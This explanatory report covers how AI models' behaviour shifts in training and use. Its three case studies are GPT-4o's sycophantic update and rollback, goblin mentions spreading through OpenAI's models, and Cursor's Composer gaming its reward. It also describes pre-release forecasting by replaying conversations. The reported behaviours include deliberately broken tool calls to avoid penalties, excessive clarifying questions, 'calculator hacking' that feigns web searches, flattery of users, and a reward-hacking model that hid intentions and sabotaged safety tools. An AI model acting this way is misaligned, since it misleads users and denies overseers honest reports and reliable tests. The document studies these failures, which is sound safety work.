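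Van der Weij and colleagues verified their framework on different training pipelines and models. The o3 experiment is consistent with the framework but does not test its prediction about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same computing power, some on few environments and others on many, then measure reward-seeking in each.

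At least one developer already uses this kind of theory to forecast its own training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's behaviour after fine-tuning helps predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically in between. The developer therefore combined each behaviour's starting frequency with the advantage it had under the reward signal. In each batch of training, the model's preference for a behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, grows by

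Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of answers that contain the behaviour, Ā is how far those answers score above the average for their prompt, in standardised units, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The developer compared its predictions with the results of 318 training runs and found that using both quantities made them more accurate.

The formula also suggests why problems can seem to appear suddenly. If a behaviour keeps the same advantage over its alternatives, growing from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of answers takes about ten times as many batches as growing from 1 to 2 percent. The behaviour can therefore stay rare for most of a training run and then spread quickly. At 0.1 percent, a test of 500 answers would miss it about 61 percent of the time.

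### From altered models to ordinary updates

Most of these experiments used small models or data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Their percentages do not transfer to a normal update of a commercial chatbot, where most of the data is good and the developer adds safety training. Some of the mechanisms may transfer, since emergent misalignment has appeared both in a model with 0.5 billion weights and in GPT-4o.

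Evidence from more realistic training is mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model trained in coding environments it had used for Claude. After learning to hack rewards, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, though the researchers had not trained it to do any of these things, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Harmless training can also have side effects. For example, self-training agents lost refusals, and creature metaphors spread through OpenAI's models.

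Such side effects are hard to measure. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the small model Qwen3-4B seemed to become misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless, real-life datasets. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the usual automatic scoring method had exaggerated the problem by wrongly counting several types of answer as misaligned. A developer that relied on the automatic score could reject a good update or learn to ignore the warnings.

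Prediction is improving where researchers know which behaviour to look for. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents did in the new environments. A developer could use this to guess what an agent will pursue, though the features that stand out to an agent may differ from those an engineer would notice.

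Developers can use the Beam formula to forecast flattery, for example, but only if they have already counted flattering answers and know how the reward signal scores them.

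## Developers' accounts of three products that changed in use

Experiments on deliberately altered models show what can go wrong in training, but not whether a developer's ordinary checks would catch it. Developers have the best evidence on that, because they hold the test results, training data and usage records. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have published accounts of three cases. GPT-4o flattered its users, several generations of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and Cursor's coding model learned to avoid work that might lower its score.

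### An update that users liked in testing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

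A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal's share drops to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever users' ratings have more than a third of the weight, even if neither signal has become less accurate.

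OpenAI's shorter explanation a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People rate an answer when they read it, which may be months before they learn whether the advice was good. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could worsen flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The winner among these was a version staff called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The table combines their reporting with OpenAI's account.

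| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Written rules (Model Spec) | Already discouraged sycophancy |
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety tests | Good enough to launch, but none measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users preferred the answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |

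OpenAI then had to decide whether a few employees' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good measurements. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The warnings may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. But managers who read only OpenAI's account would conclude that they need more sensitive testers, when they may instead need to listen to the ones they have.

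A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A developer could run a simple test by asking the model for its opinion of the same business plan twice, presenting it once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests but had not made them part of its launch process.

### A quick rollback to another flattering version

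OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that users soon filled social media with examples of its overeager tone. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

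OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers were trying not to cause new faults.

Users had liked the same model in the A/B test. They may have complained later because compliments that are pleasant at first become suspicious when they are constant. Goldman enjoyed the praise for her outlines until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Users could also see on social media that ChatGPT was calling everyone brilliant, which someone rating answers alone could not. Or the people who complained may have been a vocal minority whose views would not show up in an average.

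Changing the system prompt was the fastest fix but a weak one. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the prompts from before and after the change. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone, and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that such an instruction might only teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

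The rollback had a more serious weakness, which was that it removed only the worst of the flattery. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, and described its answers as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Without a sycophancy test, it also had no scores from earlier versions to help it decide how far back to go.

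### What is known about harm to users

HH was fully public for only about four days, so it probably caused little of the harm people now associate with GPT-4o. Some warning signs came earlier, in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

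Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

These cases do not establish how many crises ChatGPT caused. Some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway, and reporters are more likely to hear about dramatic cases than quiet ones. But families may never learn that a relative was using a chatbot, so the number of people who had crises while using it could be much higher than 50.

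OpenAI could not answer the question from its own monitoring. In early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company had no baseline for these signs when the complaints arrived.

OpenAI did have one relevant study. In autumn 2024, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use was not necessarily the cause, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the finding was a reason to be careful with daily return rates, a measure that counted in HH's favour a few months later.

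OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among users in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The third column applies these estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users that autumn. The last column gives the results of clinicians' comparison of an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
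|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The first two rows cover people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged 5 in 10,000 healthy users, those errors alone would produce a rate of almost 0.05 percent, which is most of the 0.07 percent in the first row.

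The estimates also cannot show whether GPT-4o's updates made things worse. They describe users in autumn 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and OpenAI published no comparable figures from before March.

### Better scores on new tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

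For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

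The figures from real conversations are the stronger evidence, because a model can learn to avoid only the habits that a training score penalises. But if OpenAI measured real use with a similar scoring method, its figures could miss the same kinds of flattery. A 75 percent reduction also leaves a quarter of the original amount.

In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. The August version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 27 percent of difficult conversations about mental health, and the October version did so in 92 percent. For emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50 to 97 percent.

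Part of these increases could come from how OpenAI chose the questions. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new tests used cases that existing models were not yet answering ideally. Suppose a model has a random 90 percent chance of answering any question well. If a developer collects 100 questions that the model just answered badly and asks them again, the unchanged model will answer about 90 of them well. Real failures are less random, so the effect is probably smaller. A developer can measure it by running the old model again on the same questions.

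The clinicians also found improvement, but the gains were smaller, although they compared the October model with GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved this, and that its latest models in October 2025 stayed over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations.

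OpenAI's promise to block launches over hard-to-measure concerns is harder to check, because outsiders can't see a launch that managers quietly cancel. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Partners trying the model at work may be good at finding bugs, but they use it very differently from a lonely person who talks to it every night.

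### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users did not want the safer model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, they complained that it had forgotten their rapport and did not follow the private language they had developed with the old model. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users almost immediately. In mid-October he announced that a new version of ChatGPT would behave more like GPT-4o for users who wanted that.

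That month the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI was again pursuing the kind of metric on which HH had done well, but it now had tests for sycophancy.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions after OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10 percent of the online discussions it examined, and a loss of trust in only 1.3 percent. One participant who worked in mental health defended the affirming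 style. People who post about chatbots are not typical users, but a developer that relied on their requests would have little reason to remove the flattery.

GPT-4o therefore remained available for more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI reversed the bad update in a day but took much longer to withdraw the model, which people had become attached to.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Other families also sued, and by June 2026 a California court had combined 12 cases. A motion covering eight of them listed the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The combined cases concern GPT-4o in particular, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents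 some of the plaintiffs. Microsoft is also a defendant.

By December 1 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg argues that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A state case concerns his killing of his mother. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case ended, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

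Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

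OpenAI calls the flattery a mistake that its tests missed, whereas the states call it a way to keep people using the product. The published evidence supports part of each account. Nobody has shown that OpenAI set out to make a sycophantic model, but after staff raised concerns, managers chose a version that brought people back more often. Testimony and internal documents could show how much those return rates influenced the decision.

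### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increases did not seem alarming, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

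The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI's staff used Codex to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the scores, this would have happened in roughly half.

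That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not in others, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the Nerdy prompt tripled from 1 to 3 percent of answers, mentions without it might triple from 0.02 to 0.06 percent.

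OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other, much as the effects of narrow training spread in the experiments on insecure code. It also found that the habit had spread through fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so later training made the model more likely to use the word, and it then produced more such answers for developers to reuse. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. It also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

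OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for questions where such creatures are clearly relevant.

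The explanation is convincing, but OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would be training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward to see whether goblins still became more common. Later models cannot fully replace this test because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, so either change could be responsible if the goblins disappear.

### Why a harmless habit is informative

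Nobody had asked for goblins, and no attacker had tried to plant them. OpenAI could count the words exactly, without a judge to decide whether each answer was acceptable, so it could trace this accidental habit from a reward signal to the whole product and then into a successor. Tracing a habit such as sounding too certain is much harder.

Users and employees noticed the goblins because the word is odd. No test score had fallen and no training measurement had jumped. If the Nerdy reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers, those could have spread in the same way, and each answer would have looked normal on its own. Replaying old conversations through a new model before release can reveal such shifts, but someone has to decide what to count.

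A rollback would have been of little use because the habit grew over several generations. Removing it completely would have meant returning to a model from before GPT-5.1 and losing months of improvements. The prompt instruction in Codex suppressed the words without removing the tendency, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.

About four months passed between the first count in November and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. A dangerous habit would probably not last as long, because OpenAI saw no urgency in November and would have investigated a rise in dangerous medical advice more quickly. The more general problem is that a developer may be training the next model while still investigating the current one, so the next model may already have the fault by the time the developer finds it.

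### A coding model that avoided penalties

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains the model on real users' reactions, using reinforcement learning (RL).

Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model, turns their reactions into reward signals and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Training on real use avoids a weakness of simulated programming tasks, which can imitate a computer well but imitate its user badly. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Training on answers from older versions makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour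 that has stopped being useful.

In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the method made users 3.13 percent less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message, and the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code. Responses also came 10.3 percent faster.

The model also learned two ways to avoid low scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer began producing invalid calls, apparently on purpose, on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

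Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1, and an example discarded because of a broken call scores 0. Attempting a task with a 30 percent chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, which is worse than making a broken call. In general, an attempt averages 2p − 1 points, where p is the chance of success, so a broken call scores higher whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then scores −1, so trying is better whenever success is possible.

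The second problem was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so no single question was clearly a fault. But the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply.

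Cursor's staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the edit rate. As with the content flags for o4-mini, they did not need to predict the problem, because avoiding edits lowers the edit rate however the model does it. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the broken tool calls, or whether either problem affected the results of the tests before each release.

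Retraining every five hours also limits what those checks can find. Cursor can produce up to 33 versions a week, so it cannot run a week-long A/B test on each one before releasing the next. If a fault takes a day to become visible, Cursor may have released four or five newer versions by then, each trained on data from a version that could already have had the fault. But the short cycle also lets Cursor release a correction within hours.

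### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and turns it into scores. But they argue that the hacks are harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it does not work, which helps developers find the flaw.

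GPT-4o is a strong counterexample. In the A/B test, real users preferred the flawed version and came back to it more often. The reward was consistent with what they liked at that moment, and training on more of their ratings would have made the flattery worse.

Programming gives users better evidence than conversation does. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, or delete it a day later, and Cursor measures whether edits survive. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may not learn otherwise for a year. The claim is therefore more plausible for errors that users can see quickly than for a security flaw in code that otherwise works, because the programmer keeps the flawed edit and it counts as a success.

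Even Composer's own hacks only partly support Jackson and colleagues' argument, which requires a reward that "truly captures what users want". In both cases the reward failed to do so, because the function did not count broken calls or unwritten edits. Users' reactions therefore did not correct the model, and employees had to find the problem and change the function.

Developers can also catch a cheating model without waiting for users to complain. Cursor trained its next models partly on invented tasks, such as restoring a feature that another agent had deleted from a program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model sometimes found traces of the missing code instead of rewriting it. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies how other code can call the function. In another it reconstructed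 a programming interface from compiled Java code. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

GPT-4o's users eventually exposed its flattery through public complaints rather than ratings. A developer that reads complaints as well as scores is more likely to notice when the two disagree. This may matter more for Cursor as its agents take on longer tasks. Users now react within about an hour, but Cursor expects them to check on future agents only every few hours or less often. Their feedback will then cover a complete result, which is easier to judge, but more can go wrong before anyone looks.

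### Which failures developers publish

These accounts contain facts that outsiders could hardly have found. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compared the scores that a reward signal gave to answers with and without mentions of goblins, and no customer could have known that Cursor was discarding invalid tool calls. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen in a commercial product, but these three can't show how often it happens, because the companies chose which cases to describe.

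The developers also had reasons to publish these three accounts. Millions of people had already seen GPT-4o's flattery, so silence would have looked worse than an explanation. The goblins were funny and hurt nobody. Cursor's article promotes its training method, and it describes two problems the company had already solved. In all three cases, the developer could explain the cause and announce a fix.

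Failures that lack these features are less likely to appear. A developer cannot describe a harm it has not noticed, and may not want to describe one it does not understand or has not fixed. If an attacker could still exploit a weakness, the developer has a good reason to keep the details private. A company also has little incentive to report that a harmful feature is profitable or that it cancelled a launch at the last minute, although other developers could learn a lot from near misses.

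Published accounts can be incomplete too. OpenAI was unusually frank about its decision to launch the GPT-4o update, but its explanation does not mention the daily return rates or the sycophancy of the version the company restored. Journalists reported both months later. Their account is also imperfect, because some employees spoke anonymously and may have wanted to defend their own part in the decision, but the two accounts together give a fuller picture than either alone.

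Lawsuits may make developers less open. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' October 2026 complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act against users' intentions. This gives companies' lawyers good reason to prefer shorter reports on future failures.

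## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer that commits to a number before release, and can then compare it with what happens, has less choice about what to report than one that writes an account afterwards. OpenAI has done this for its GPT-5 models with a method called Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to the previous one.

### Replaying old conversations

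OpenAI announced the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search goes through the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
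4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each one. The grader then counts how often each kind occurs, and these rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

OpenAI's older safety tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They are good for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 percent of the difficult harassment prompts, while the grader found harassment in about 0.06 percent of its replies in ordinary use. A random sample of conversations can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

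The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may not hold in those cases.

### How close the forecasts came

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers used conversations with each of the first three models to forecast the behaviour of the next. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models were in use, so GPT-5.4 is the stricter test. They registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. On April 20, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved version of the method, and nobody on the team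 looked at the real rates until the next day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered but does not mention the revision.

Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were off by at least that much. If OpenAI forecasts 10 bad replies per 100,000 and is off by a factor of 1.5, the real rate is either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Over a billion replies, that would mean 150,000 or about 67,000 bad replies instead of the expected 100,000.

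The table shows seven of the 20 revised forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
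| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For a decision about a release, it may be enough to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI could compare replay with its difficult prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three forecasts, 13 of the 27 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction for 12 of them and the difficult prompts for 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported replay's result as 92 percent, which is correct but rests on only 13 cases. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as good as chance.

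Replay was also compared with the simplest forecast, that every rate will stay the same. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score on the registered measure was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that large changes are the important ones to get right, which is reasonable, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it cannot tell beforehand which of replay's forecasts are likely to be closer.

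The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before the release, scored better than the difficult prompts on seven of nine kinds of disallowed content, but an average advantage that large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. That figure fell to 0.6 percent with the April revision, then rose to 4.7 percent after the researchers corrected mistakes in the numbers they had used for comparison. They published all three results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on details of the method.

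Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI used replay to forecast that about 0.056 percent of replies might break its harassment rules before filters and other safeguards took effect. It called the method experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a week, a harm slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 5,000 times a week. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 200,000 replies would only rule out rates above about three in 200,000, with 95% confidence.

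### A misbehaviour that nobody was testing for

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and considers it a form of reward hacking. OpenAI had no test for it before the model's release. Researchers later replayed old GPT-5 conversations using GPT-5.1 and found that their automated search would have revealed the problem before release. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary requests.

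This is direct evidence that a developer can find an unforeseen problem before release without first describing it. But it is a single case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it.

For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 real replies, and a search of some 700,000 conversations found none. This result assumes that the search never misses a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. An experiment in the GPT-5.5 system card casts doubt on this assumption. OpenAI took a monitor that rates the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4 and removed one known category at a time from its instructions. Of the cases that deserved a 3, the monitor still rated 95 percent at 2 or higher, but it gave fewer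 than half a 3. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor would usually give a serious new behaviour a raised rating, but often one too low to bring it to a person's attention.

Calculator hacking was hard to forecast even after it had been found. For GPT-5.4, the researchers used replay to forecast a sharp fall to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate more than tripled to 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates would have matched if the replay had copied the live product perfectly, but they did not, and these mismatches accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers mainly suspect the cause is that they generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, a difference they say they have since fixed.

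### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute that anyone can download, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

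The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When tested on these conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

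The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as false claims about finished work. WildChat contains few agent tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this text from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the hidden text contained doubts.

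The researchers then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out bias.

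An academic group or government institute could therefore use public conversations to compare models and look for common faults without asking a developer for data. It could not confirm the rates it found without the private conversations. OpenAI has also checked WildChat only against its own models, and WildChat's conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models. Other developers could make the method more useful to outsiders by publishing the same comparison for their own models.

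### Forecasting what is too rare to sample

Replaying more conversations is an inefficient way to find rarer harms. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n it often follows

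−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. In the made-up example below, every tenfold increase in n halves the exponent of ten in the probability.

| One query in | Has at least this chance of producing the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
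| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
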